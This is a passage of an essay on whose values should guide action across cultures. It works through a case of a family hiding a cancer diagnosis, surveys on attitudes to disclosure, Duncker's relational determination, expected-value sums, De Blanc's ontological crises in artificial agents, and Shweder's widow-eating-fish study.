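# Whose Values Should Guide Action When Cultures Understand the Good Differently

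## Shared value words and different judgements about what to do

People in almost every society believe that one should do what is good, but they still disagree about what to do. Some of the most stubborn disagreements are between well-meaning people who use the same value words. In ethics, philosophers try to work out who is right in such disputes, while in metaethics they study what moral words mean, whether moral claims can be true, and how anyone could know. Both matter when people from different cultures must agree on one course of action, because those people may hold different beliefs about the world as well as different ideas of a good life.

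A well-studied example comes from medicine. A 64-year-old man goes into hospital with stomach pains, and tests show an incurable cancer that has spread. His daughter hears the result first and asks the doctor not to tell him, but to say he has a lump that needs treatment. Her mother and brothers agree. They think the word "cancer" would frighten him so badly that he would stop eating and give up, and that a family ought to bear such news for a man who is already weak. The doctor thinks he has choices to make about his treatment and his last months, and that he will stop trusting her if he finds out she lied. He has not said what he wants. Nobody would gain personally from hiding the diagnosis, and everyone involved wants what is good for him. We will call this the diagnosis case.

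The case is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. For *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 relatives of adult cancer patients at five hospitals in the Chinese province of Jiangsu in 2024 and 2025. Some families called the cancer a lump and described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. One relative recalled that the doctor kept insisting on the patient's right to know, while the family held back "out of fear that it would devastate him". The doctors mostly gave way to the families, but the secret was hard to keep. One father looked up his symptoms online and went quiet, and one mother walked into the consulting room and asked the doctor what was wrong with her. Other families told the patient early on. A teacher's wife did so because her husband made the family's decisions and she could not see how to keep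 the diagnosis from him.

### Surveys of attitudes to disclosure

For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, and asked what the doctor should tell the patient and who should decide about life support.

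| Group | Doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | Doctor should tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should make the decision about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Ethnicity predicted the answers better than schooling, income or any other factor in the analysis. At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family, so the groups disagreed only about whether the doctor should also tell the patient.

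Answers varied within cultures as well as between them, so the table should not be read as giving one answer for each of the four. Korean Americans split almost evenly on whether to tell a patient the diagnosis, and 25% of those aged 81 or over favoured telling, against 52% of the younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, the figure was 83% for people who used more English and mixed more with English speakers, and 60% for the rest. Attitudes also change over time. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer, and a 1979 repeat in which 97% made it their policy to tell them. Their own sample is also limited, because they recruited by quota, in one city region, and only among older people.

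Their question concerned a patient in general. Later researchers in East Asia put similar questions to patients and relatives separately, and found that patients favoured disclosure more than relatives did. In Korea, *The Attitudes of Cancer Patients and Their Families* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2004) found that 96.1% of 380 patients thought a patient should be told of a terminal illness, compared with 76.9% of 281 relatives. *Experiences and attitudes of patients with terminal cancer and their family caregivers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2010) surveyed patients whose doctors had already judged them terminally ill, along with their carers, and found a smaller gap, 78.6% against 69.6%. The gap is widest in mainland China. *Information disclosure to cancer patients in Mainland China* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 studies and estimated that 89.6% of patients wanted to know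 their diagnosis, 50.0% of families favoured telling them, and 59.3% of patients actually knew. The estimate for families is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 33% to 67%, but even the top of that range is well below the figure for patients.

The samples behind these numbers may lean towards people who already know their diagnosis and are glad of it, because a patient whose family has hidden the cancer cannot easily fill in a questionnaire for cancer patients. A survey of the general public avoids this problem. In *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004) asked 246 Tokyo residents in their forties and fifties to imagine having terminal cancer. Of those who answered, 85.4% wanted the full diagnosis. Only 32.2% wanted to hear at once, and in full, how long they were likely to live, and half wanted no more than a general idea. So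 "telling him the truth" covers several acts, and a person can want some of them but not others.

### Four questions in one dispute

The daughter and the doctor could disagree about the facts, what "good" means, which view of the good is correct, or who has the right to decide. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The family predicts that the news will harm him. In *The impact on quality of life from informing diagnosis*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2020) pooled studies that compared patients who knew their diagnosis with patients who did not, and found no difference in general quality of life. They graded this evidence as very low in quality. None of the 23 studies in their review was a randomised trial, and families probably tell the patients they think are strong enough to bear it, which would make disclosure look better than it is. The pooled results weaken the family's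 broader prediction of misery, but they do not measure survival. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia*, a review of research in the region, lists the belief that distress may hasten death among the reasons for silence. If the family does not tell him, he may still guess. In the 2010 Korean survey, about 28% of patients had guessed that they were dying because they were getting worse, and Yun and colleagues found more distress and a poorer quality of life among these patients than among those who had been told.

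Suppose that better studies settled all of this and showed the news to be harmless. The daughter might still want it kept from her father. She may have in mind an untroubled old age among people who carry his burdens for him when she speaks of his good, while the doctor may mean a life that he directs himself. If they use the word "good" for two different things, they are talking past each other, like an American and an Englishman who argue about whether football players may run with the ball in their hands. Whether "good" can differ in meaning between speakers like this depends on what gives such a word its meaning, and philosophers hold rival theories about that.

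But perhaps both sides do mean the same thing by a value word, and one of them is wrong about it. Blackhall and colleagues suggest that people with a family-centred view of medical decisions may value the harmony of the family above the autonomy of its members. No survey can establish whether that ranking is correct. Appeals to tradition can't settle it either, because the same tradition can contain reasons for both sides. Hu and colleagues point out that families who conceal a diagnosis appeal to the Confucian value of harmony, but that concealment conflicts with the Confucian virtue of trustworthiness.

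Who has the authority to decide is a separate question from what is best for the patient. The doctor could believe that silence would be best for her patient and still hold that the choice is his. The daughter could come to think he should be told and still defer to an uncle, as one family in Jiangsu did over a grandmother's diagnosis. Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want the information or would rather leave everything to the family, and then respect the answer. This works well for a patient who is glad to let the family decide. But it gives the family less than it wants, because asking already puts the patient in charge, and he may guess a good deal about his illness from the question.

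### Basic terms

"Good", "right" and "ought" express *thin concepts*, which evaluate but describe little. Someone who hears only that a decision was good learns almost nothing about what happened. A *thick concept* describes and evaluates at once. Courage and cruelty are examples, and so is filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents. One of the relatives in Jiangsu wondered whether it would be "unfilial" to give up on a father's treatment so early. Calling that choice unfilial would both describe it and condemn it.

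A *concept* is a shared general idea, such as justice or the good, and a *conception* is a particular account of what it requires. Two brothers dividing an inheritance may share the concept of fairness but hold different conceptions of it. One might think fairness requires equal halves, while the other thinks whoever nursed their mother should get more.

People can also disagree about what to do because they have different *world models*, meaning their beliefs about what exists, what causes what and what is likely to happen. Someone who believes that dead ancestors watch over the living will expect a careless burial to have consequences that a neighbour without that belief will not, even if both care equally about the family's welfare.

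The doctor may not know whether the news will make her patient depressed. This is factual uncertainty, which evidence can reduce. Even if she knew exactly how he would take the news, she might still be unsure whether an anxious month with the truth is better for him than a peaceful month without it. This is *moral uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what is right or good.

People also disagree about what kind of claim a moral claim is. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. For a realist, if the doctor ought to tell this patient, a family that disagrees is mistaken, whatever its customs.

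*Moral relativism* is the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group or person. "The doctor ought to tell him" might be true relative to her profession's standards and false relative to the family's.

*Expressivism* is the view that moral claims express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. On this view, the doctor and the family disagree roughly as two people do when they share a car but want to drive to different towns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains this kind of disagreement as a clash of attitudes that no single course of action can satisfy.

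### From different customs to relative truth

Writers noticed early that customs differ and that each people finds its own natural. In the third book of his *Histories*, from the fifth century BC, the Greek historian Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said they wouldn't do it for any sum. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, what they would take to burn them, and they cried out and begged him not to say such things. Both groups wanted to honour their dead. Herodotus took the story to show that custom is king, and that only a madman would mock what other peoples hold sacred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), ancient philosophers whom such differences led to doubt objective morality tended to conclude that nobody has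 moral knowledge, and few argued that moral truth differs from one society to another.

Moral relativism became prominent only in the twentieth century, chiefly through anthropology. Early anthropologists shared the general European assumption that their own morals were superior. Franz Boas, working in the United States, challenged this assumption. He and his students, among them Ruth Benedict, Melville Herskovits and Margaret Mead, put forward influential forms of moral relativism. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association stated that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show that one culture's values are better than another's. Anthropologists never all agreed with this, and some later advocated for human rights.

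The 1947 position goes well beyond what fieldwork could establish. Anthropologists can gather evidence for what philosophers call descriptive moral relativism, the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morals and that these disagreements matter much more than whatever the societies agree on. Some critics doubt even this claim. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. That claim does not follow from moral disagreement, however deep. People once disagreed about whether bad air or dirty water spreads cholera, but dirty water spread it even in towns where everybody blamed the air. Metaethical relativism could also be true without deep disagreement, because even if the whole world adopted a single moral code, its truth might still depend on the standards that people happened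 to share.

A relativist can reply that more evidence would not end moral disputes, unlike the one about cholera. This is a serious reply, but it needs more support than the fact of diversity provides. The relativist has to show that much of the disagreement is *fundamental moral disagreement*, which would remain even if both sides agreed on all the non-moral facts and reasoned well. The relativist also has to show that relativism explains this disagreement better than rival views do. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who used the variety of moral codes to argue that there are no moral facts, acknowledged that his conclusion does not follow directly from that variety. The same variety has led others to expressivism and to scepticism.

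Realists can accept that the right act varies from place to place. Until the 1980s, for example, Japanese doctors routinely withheld cancer diagnoses. The article *Cultural context in medical ethics* argues that this may have been ethical in its setting, but that harmful experiments on people who had not consented, such as those Japanese doctors carried out in the Second World War, are wrong in any setting. Doctors following a single principle of care for the patient could rightly withhold a diagnosis where it brings disgrace and disclose it where it brings help.

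Relativism does not imply tolerance either, although many people defend it for the sake of tolerance. If moral truth depends on a society's standards, then tolerant people do wrong in a society whose standards demand persecution.

In the diagnosis case, both a relativist and a realist can explain the forty-point gap between Korean American and European American respondents in Los Angeles. The realist could say that one group has misjudged how bad news affects a sick person, or what matters most in the time that person has left.

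## How a picture of the world turns an abstract value into a judgement

Both explanations assume that the two groups were judging the same act. They heard the same description of a patient with incurable cancer, but telling him the diagnosis may not have meant the same thing to everyone. One respondent might see it as trusting a man with the facts about his own life, while another sees it as leaving a weak man alone with a burden his family ought to carry. These two people could care about the same things and still give opposite answers.

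Karl Duncker made an argument of this kind against ethical relativism in 1939, and Solomon Asch developed it in 1952. Both were Gestalt psychologists, who held that people understand each part of a situation through the whole, and both thought this was true of moral judgement too.

### The meaning of an act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that "the same thing is thought bad by one person and good by another" and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Duncker asked whether the two people are really judging the same thing.

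Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* recounts Duncker's example of moneylending. In biblical times, charging interest on a loan was the sin of usury, while today people accept it as routine. Early borrowers were mostly people in desperate need, so a lender who charged them interest was profiting from their misfortune. Under capitalism, a borrower often puts the money into a business and expects to make a profit, so it seems fair for the lender to get a share. Someone who objects to exploiting the needy, and who thinks partners should share their profits, can condemn the ancient loan and accept the modern one without changing their values. Duncker concluded that there are "two different meanings of money-lending", and that people value each differently.

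If Duncker is right, people today should still object to loans that resemble the ancient ones, and many do. They accept business loans but despise a lender who charges a hungry family a ruinous rate.

Duncker defined the "meaning" of an act as the features of the situation as the person understands it, such as who needs the money and what they will do with it. He hypothesized that people everywhere who understand an act in the same way also value it in the same way. Philosophers often use the example of a people who kill their parents before they grow frail, because they believe that the dead stay for ever in the condition in which they died. An outsider who doesn't know about this belief will think that these people do not love their parents. Once he learns of it, he can see the killing as a last service to the parents, done out of the same love that makes him nurse his own parents to the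 end.

Asch called this idea *relational determination*. The value of an act depends on its meaning, and its meaning depends on its context. He thought relativists were committed to the opposite view, that "one can connect to the identical situation different and opposed evaluations". He also thought they shared a mistake with absolutists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the circumstances. Both treat an act's meaning as fixed apart from its context. The absolutist says that lying to a patient is wrong without asking what the lie meant to the people who told it. The relativist collects such verdicts from many societies, also without asking this, and concludes from their disagreement that there is no common standard.

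The thesis threatens descriptive relativism because it implies that much moral disagreement that seems fundamental is really disagreement about the situation. But it does not establish moral realism, because metaethical relativism or expressivism could still be true if everyone had the same basic values.

Duncker's thesis can easily become true by definition. Ragsdale applies it to abortion, arguing that opponents generally believe the foetus is fully human and supporters generally deny it, so the two sides are evaluating different things. But two doctors could agree on every fact about foetal development and still disagree about whether a foetus is "fully human", because the phrase partly expresses a view about how one ought to treat it. In that case, Ragsdale has only moved the moral disagreement into the description of the act. The daughter in the diagnosis case could do the same by saying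 that telling her father would mean abandoning him. To test the thesis, a researcher has to describe what an act means without including a moral verdict in the description. The moneylending example allows this, because a historian can find out whether borrowers were destitute without deciding whether interest is wrong.

It is also hard to know whether what people take a value to mean determines how highly they rank it, or the other way round. In an earlier study, Ragsdale asked people to rank a list of values and then explain what each one meant to them. Someone who ranked equality first meant something very different by it from someone who ranked it last. Duncker would expect this, but people may also describe equality as forced sameness because they already dislike it. Similarly, a family that cannot bear to break bad news has a motive to believe that the news would kill the person who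 hears it.

### When talking about harm can cause it

In 1988, Joseph Carrese had just finished his hospital training and gone to work as a doctor on the Navajo reservation. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Ethics in the Balance* (2015) describes how he told a middle-aged man, through an interpreter, that he had diabetes, and explained the medication and the risks of not taking it. The man sat in silence, then walked out and never came back. Other patients also refused treatment after Carrese warned them what might happen without it. He did not understand why until he learned that many traditional Navajos believe language shapes reality, so that talking about the complications of a disease may bring them on.

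The man never explained himself, but if he held this belief, he and Carrese disagreed about cause and effect. Both would have wanted to avoid the complications. Carrese expected his warning to make them less likely, because a patient who knows the risks has a reason to take his medicine. The patient would have thought that naming each risk made it more likely.

Carrese and Lorna Rhodes later interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, eight of them health care providers, for a 1995 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to Health Progress' *Trends and Ideas* (1995), the informants believed that healing requires people to think and talk "in the Beauty Way", which means keeping to what is positive. The researchers asked 22 of them about advance directives, documents that set out the treatment people would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Only three found the idea somewhat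 acceptable, and ten refused to discuss it because they thought it was too dangerous.

"Too dangerous" is a judgement about risk, so this answer supports Duncker. An American hospital that asks every patient about advance directives and a Navajo family that refuses to talk about them may both be trying to protect the patient. But the Beauty Way is also a standard for how people ought to speak, and a person might keep to it out of respect even after they stop believing that words can cause illness. The informants who worked for the Indian Health Service and had Western medical training said that staff somehow need to raise these matters with every patient. Health Progress' summary doesn't show whether these informants had given up the belief or still held it and put their professional duty first.

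Carrese and Rhodes described the view as traditional but widely held. They did not claim to speak for all Navajos, and added that some may expect a frank discussion of risks. The review *The effect of language discordance on the experience of palliative care* mentions people elsewhere who avoid the subject of death because they believe that talking about it will cause it.

Ragsdale (2021), in *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience*, argues that differences in value may be factual differences in how people understand a situation, and that they may therefore be reconcilable. The Navajo case gives some reason to doubt that this would make them reconcilable. Doctors give their gravest warnings to their sickest patients, so bad outcomes often follow grave warnings. To someone who believes that the warning causes the outcome, each such case will seem to confirm it.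 The doctor has a better explanation, but the patient would have to trust a good deal of medicine to find it more convincing.

### The diagnosis case as a sum

Decision theorists have a standard way to combine what someone believes with what they value. List the possible outcomes of an act, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability if the act is done, and add up the results:

value of an act = sum over outcomes of (probability × value)

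Suppose that everyone in the diagnosis case agrees about the values. Telling the patient is worth +10 if the news does him no harm, because he can then plan his treatment and his last months. It is worth −20 if the news does harm him. Silence is worth 0. The numbers are invented, but they are enough to show how the sum works. If *p* is the chance that the news would harm him, then:

value of telling = 10 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 10 − 30*p*

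The doctor thinks the chance of harm is 2%, so by her estimate telling him scores 9.4, and she should tell him. The daughter thinks the chance is 60%, so by her estimate telling him scores −8, and she should keep quiet. Telling and silence score the same when the chance is one third, and above that silence is better.

People on the same side of that line can have very different beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% will both tell the patient, while someone who puts it at 36% will stay silent. So agreement about what to do is poor evidence that people share a world model, and disagreement may come from a small difference in their estimates.

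Some families have had experiences that would lead them to an estimate as high as the daughter's 60%. In *Refugee Family Health Brokers' (FHBs') Experiences with Health Care Providers*, a study of refugees who help relatives deal with doctors, one refugee recalled: "My mother almost died from just hearing the news". One frightening case is a weak basis for an estimate about patients in general, but a daughter who has watched her father react to bad news for forty years may know something about him that the doctor does not.

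Two people can also give different probabilities and both be right, because the same act has different effects in different places. The review *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* reports a survey by Parsons and colleagues of cancer doctors in Japan and the United States. Among the Japanese doctors, 63.3% feared that a patient would face stigma and isolation if the community learned of the illness, compared with 6.6% of the Americans. If families do lose more friends over a cancer diagnosis in Japan than in the United States, both groups may have judged their own surroundings correctly. A large difference in what people expect does not always produce an equally large difference in what they do. The doctors' practices on disclosure differed much less, at least on one measure, with only 16.3% of the Japanese doctors leaving it to the family to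 tell the patient, compared with 6.9% of the Americans.

The sum can also include some considerations that are not about consequences. The doctor may think that lying to a patient wrongs him even if he never finds out. She can count the lie as part of the outcome of silence, with a value of, say, −5. Silence is then worth −5 instead of 0, and the verdict changes at a chance of one half instead of one third. The daughter, who puts the chance at 60%, would still keep quiet. A doctor who thinks she must never lie, whatever the consequences, cannot give the lie a number, because she is not willing to weigh it against other things.

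### Why choices do not reveal values

Choices depend on both beliefs and values, so in general we can't infer people's values from their choices alone. A family that hides a diagnosis may care about honesty as much as one that reveals it. The essay *Value uncertainty* compares inferring values from behaviour to fitting a curve, because many different sets of values could explain the same behaviour. A man who keeps smoking may value cigarettes more than extra years of life, or he may not know what smoking does to him.

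The same problem comes up with advance directives. *Testing a Culturally Tailored Advance Care Planning Intervention (MY WAY)*, the plan for a trial with an American Indian tribe, notes that American Indians and Alaska Natives are half as likely as non-Hispanic white people to have a living will or to have named someone to make medical decisions for them. In one group of 270 American Indians and Alaska Natives, 93% had never heard of a living will. If people have never heard of the document, we can't infer anything about their values from their not signing it, including whether they share the belief in the power of words described in the Navajo interviews.

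The difficulty remains even when everyone knows all the options. Suppose the daughter has two brothers who also want to keep quiet. The elder brother agrees with the doctor that the chance of harm is only 2%, but he thinks harming his father would be dreadful and values it at −890. Telling then scores 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 890 = −8, the same as his sister's score. Someone who saw them both refuse to tell their father couldn't know that she refuses because she thinks harm is likely, while he refuses because he thinks it would be terrible.

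A second choice might distinguish them. Suppose a nurse offers to break the news gradually. This would do as much good if the news is harmless, and half as much damage if it is not. The daughter still refuses, with a score of −2, but the elder brother accepts, with a score of 0.9. So it might seem that an observer only needs to see enough choices.

The younger brother's case shows why this is not so. He also puts the chance of harm at 2%, but he values telling at about 4.08 if it is harmless and at −600 if it causes harm.

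| Person | Chance that the news would harm him | Value of telling if harmless | Value of telling if harmful | Score for telling | Score for telling gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2% | 10 | −20 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Daughter | 60% | 10 | −20 | −8 | −2 |
| Elder brother | 2% | 10 | −890 | −8 | 0.9 |
| Younger brother | 2% | 4.08 | −600 | −8 | −2 |

The younger brother will agree with his sister about every such offer, however many the nurse makes. His values come from a general recipe. Take a possible state of the world to which one person gives the probability *p*, and in which an act has the value *v* for her. Now replace *p* with any other probability *q*, and replace *v* with *pv*/*q*. The contribution to the sum is the same as before:

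*q* × (*pv*/*q*) = *pv*

The father is either fragile, in which case the news would harm him, or sturdy. The daughter thinks it 60% likely that he is fragile, and the younger brother thinks it 2% likely. The brother multiplies all her values by 60/2, or 30, in the fragile state and by 40/98 in the sturdy state. Every act then has the same expected value for both of them, so they will always choose alike.

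This would be impossible under an assumption that decision theorists call state independence, which is that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. Suppose a good family meal is worth 5 to the daughter. For the recipe to work, the same meal has to be worth about 2 to the younger brother if their father is sturdy and 150 if he is fragile, which state independence rules out. If state independence holds, an observer can also learn what people believe by offering them a prize and asking which state they would like it to depend on. Someone who would rather win the prize if the father is fragile must think he is more likely to be fragile than sturdy.

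But in ordinary life the value of an outcome often depends on the state. Money for a home nurse is worth much more to this family if the father is fragile. The daughter might choose to win it in that state for this reason alone, even if she thought he was probably sturdy. Watching people's choices can't test the assumption of state independence either. The younger brother makes the same bets as his sister, so an observer who relied on the assumption would wrongly conclude that he too puts the chance of fragility at 60%.

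Asking people is better than watching them, because an interviewer can ask the daughter and the younger brother to suppose that the chance of harm is only 2%, and then ask again what they would do. If the daughter accepts the supposition, her score for telling rises to 9.4 and she changes her mind, while the younger brother's stays at −8. Experiments that test Duncker's thesis rely on such comparisons. But the answers can mislead, because a daughter who politely agrees to imagine a 2% chance may go on thinking it is 60%.

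### Outcomes that exist in only one picture

So far, everyone has considered the same outcomes and disagreed only about how likely or valuable they are. But people can also consider different outcomes. Suppose the daughter believes that her dead grandfather watches over the family and will be ashamed if his son dies in despair. She will then take into account the grandfather's shame, an outcome the doctor has never thought of.

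This need not cause much trouble, because the doctor can understand the idea of a watchful ancestor, add the grandfather's shame to her own list and give it a probability of zero. The method for trading beliefs against values no longer works here, because she would have to divide by zero. As long as she is certain that watchful ancestors do not exist, caring about them more cannot change her decision. But she can still calculate the sum, and she and the daughter can at least say where they differ.

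Two people's judgements are harder to compare when they divide up the same events differently. The review *Cultural Considerations in Palliative Care Provision* reports that the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people, prefer not to use the term "end-of-life" because they see death as a continuation into the next life. Hospital staff who speak of a patient's last months may think of everything he must do before it is too late. A patient who expects his life to continue after death may not see why so much has to fit into those months. He could agree with the staff about when his body will stop working, yet none of the outcomes he considers would match what they mean by the end of his life.

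Such a picture does not determine how openly a doctor should speak. The same review reports that Cree and Ojibway people in northwestern Ontario preferred their doctors to be direct and did not want false hope. Nobody could predict this preference, or its opposite, just from knowing that a community has its own view of death.

A person's picture of the world can also leave out a possible act, and they cannot be for or against that act until they understand what it is. For *Understanding advance care planning within the South Asian community*, researchers ran a focus group and found that the phrase "advance care planning" had no literal translation in Hindi, Punjabi or Urdu, and that the idea of planning ahead for future medical decisions was foreign to the participants. The researchers ended up using short stories to explain it.

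Ideas of pollution raise a similar problem. Imagine a family who believe that a death pollutes the house until someone performs a certain rite. A nurse disinfects the room and thinks she has dealt with every danger in it. She might interpret their worry as a fear of germs, as grief, or as shame before the neighbours, and each interpretation would be partly right. But the family may still feel the house is unclean after the germs have gone, the grief has faded and the neighbours have moved away.

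In the diagnosis case, the doctor cares a great deal about whether the patient decides for himself or his family decides for him. Suppose that his daughter thinks of him and his family as a single self. When the family decides, she sees it making its own decision about its own trouble, not other people taking a decision away from him. Asking her how much she values her father's independence would then mean asking her to put a value on a distinction she does not draw.

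### Ontological crises

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) stated this problem formally for artificial agents and noted that human beings face it too. An agent has an *ontology*, which is a model of the states the world can be in, and a utility function, which assigns a value to each of those states. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its values may no longer be well defined, because they are about states that the new model does not contain. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and it cannot plan until it has worked out what its goal now means.

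*Value uncertainty* gives the example of a man who cares about the welfare of his future self and then comes to believe that nobody stays the same person over time. He has to find a new way to apply his concern to the world, if he can still apply it at all.

An agent can avoid such a crisis by valuing only its own experiences, which stay the same whatever theory explains them. De Blanc rejects this for artificial agents because their builders care about changes in the world and do not want an agent that merely secures pleasant signals for itself. The daughter could similarly define her father's good as a calm state of mind, and would then not need to settle any questions about ancestors or selves. But that definition would give her no reason to object to a drug that kept him calm while his family stayed away, and she surely would object.

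De Blanc's method is to translate each state in the new model into states of the old one and use their values. If *U* gives the value of each old state and φ translates new states into old ones, then a new state *s* has the value *U*(φ(*s*)). If the translation is uncertain, a new state can count as 70% one old state and 30% another, and its value is the weighted average of theirs.

De Blanc chooses the translation by looking only at how the two models work, ignoring the names of their states. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,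 a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

De Blanc tried this on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The third column below shows the values his translation produces, rounded to whole numbers. The last column shows the result of applying the same translation to a goal he did not discuss, standing in the second of the four old locations.

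| New location | Old location it translates into | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer almost anyone would give, which is to stand at the new right end. For the other goal, it makes the middle location worth half as much as the second, but nothing in the agent's old goal supports this. The agent may have wanted to be one step from the left end, which would make the middle worth nothing, or somewhere inside the corridor but not next to the right end, which would make the middle worth as much as the second location. Both descriptions picked out the same place in the old corridor, so the agent never had to decide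 which it cared about. The method assigns half the value because the middle location behaves about equally like two old ones, which has no bearing on what the agent wanted.

People who move between cultures can be in a similar position. Suppose the daughter lives abroad for some years and comes to see her father as a separate person who makes his own decisions. She always wanted the family to deal with illness together. That might have meant that nobody should have to face it alone, or that a sick person should not have to make hard choices. At home the two always went together. Now her father could make the choices himself with his family beside him, so she has to work out which of the two mattered to her, and she can't do that from what she has learned about the world.

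Because the method matches states only by how they behave, it can also preserve the wrong thing. People who explain fevers by the anger of neglected ancestors might later learn about infection. In their new model, infection takes the place of angry ancestors, since it comes before fevers and helps to predict them. A translation built on prediction would match an infected patient to a family with an angry ancestor. These people would transfer their horror of offending the ancestors to dirty water, but their love for their grandparents would have no counterpart in the new model because it never helped to predict a fever.

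De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also requires the agent to keep the same senses and possible actions. Even in the small corridor, his program found several different solutions that it could not improve by small steps, and he reported the best of ten runs.

De Blanc's agent also has an advantage over the doctor and the daughter, because it already accepts that the new model is more accurate and so knows which way to translate. The doctor can translate the daughter's values into her own picture of the world to estimate what the daughter would want if she saw things as a doctor does. The daughter can do the same with the doctor's values, and neither has agreed that the other's picture is better. Translation may also lose information. When De Blanc translated the five locations into the old model and back, the agent could nearly recover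 its original information, but the middle location came back as itself only about 28% of the time. Something similar may happen if the doctor tells the daughter that her father should decide for himself, and the daughter, in good faith, tells her mother that the doctor wants the family to decide.

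## How much moral disagreement between cultures comes from beliefs about facts

When the doctor and the daughter misread each other, they may be mistaking a disagreement about facts for one about values, or the reverse. Duncker thought that people who understand an act the same way also value it the same way. If he was right, cultures have no fundamental moral disagreements, and better information could in principle end every moral dispute between them. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have since looked for evidence for and against this view. One of the most debated cases concerns what a widow in eastern India may eat.

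### The widow who eats fish

In 1987, Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller published a study in which people in India and the United States judged 39 short cases of someone breaking a rule. A later printing is online as *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012). The team interviewed 600 people. The Americans were 180 children aged five to thirteen and 60 adults from Jewish and Christian families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. The Indians were the same numbers of Brahman children and adults, plus 120 "Untouchables", all from the orthodox Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar.

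People in the two places agreed about some of the cases. Both groups condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog, and a father who promises his son a pen for doing well in an exam and then gives him nothing. But they disagreed about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. People in Hyde Park saw nothing wrong with this, while Brahmans thought it was a grave offence, even if nobody ever found out.

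Shweder was arguing against the psychologist Elliot Turiel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel and his collaborators had shown that young children react very differently to one child hitting another and to a child wearing pyjamas to school. Turiel concluded that moral offences involve harm, injustice or the violation of rights, and that breaches of convention do not. The widow's meal harms nobody as far as a Chicagoan can see, so if Brahmans in Bhubaneswar treat it as a moral offence, their morality covers more than Turiel's definition allows. According to a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, Shweder thinks she violates norms of purity and fails to respect her dead husband.

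Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same 1987 volume that Shweder had overlooked what his informants believed. Brahmans regarded fish as a "hot" food that arouses sexual desire. They thought a widow should seek reunion with her husband's soul, and that eating hot food would distract her and offend his spirit. In another of the 39 cases, an eldest son gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, which Brahmans believed could keep the father's soul from salvation. Given these beliefs, both acts harm someone. A Chicagoan who thought a haircut would deny his father salvation would probably put it off too.

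Different beliefs about unseen harm explain the disagreement over the son's haircut better than the disagreement over the widow's fish. Losing salvation would be a disaster by anyone's standards, so the son's critics need only believe that his haircut deprives his father of it and care about fathers in the ordinary way. But a dead husband's spirit will take offence at his widow eating fish only if he thinks she owes it to him not to. The unseen harm in her case therefore depends on a duty that the two sides already disagree about. Someone in Hyde Park could accept that the spirit exists and is angry, and still say that a dead man has no claim over what his widow eats.

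Turiel, Killen and Helwig also reinterpreted someone else's interviews. They showed that beliefs about the afterlife could explain the Brahmans' answers, but they didn't show that the answers would change if the beliefs did.

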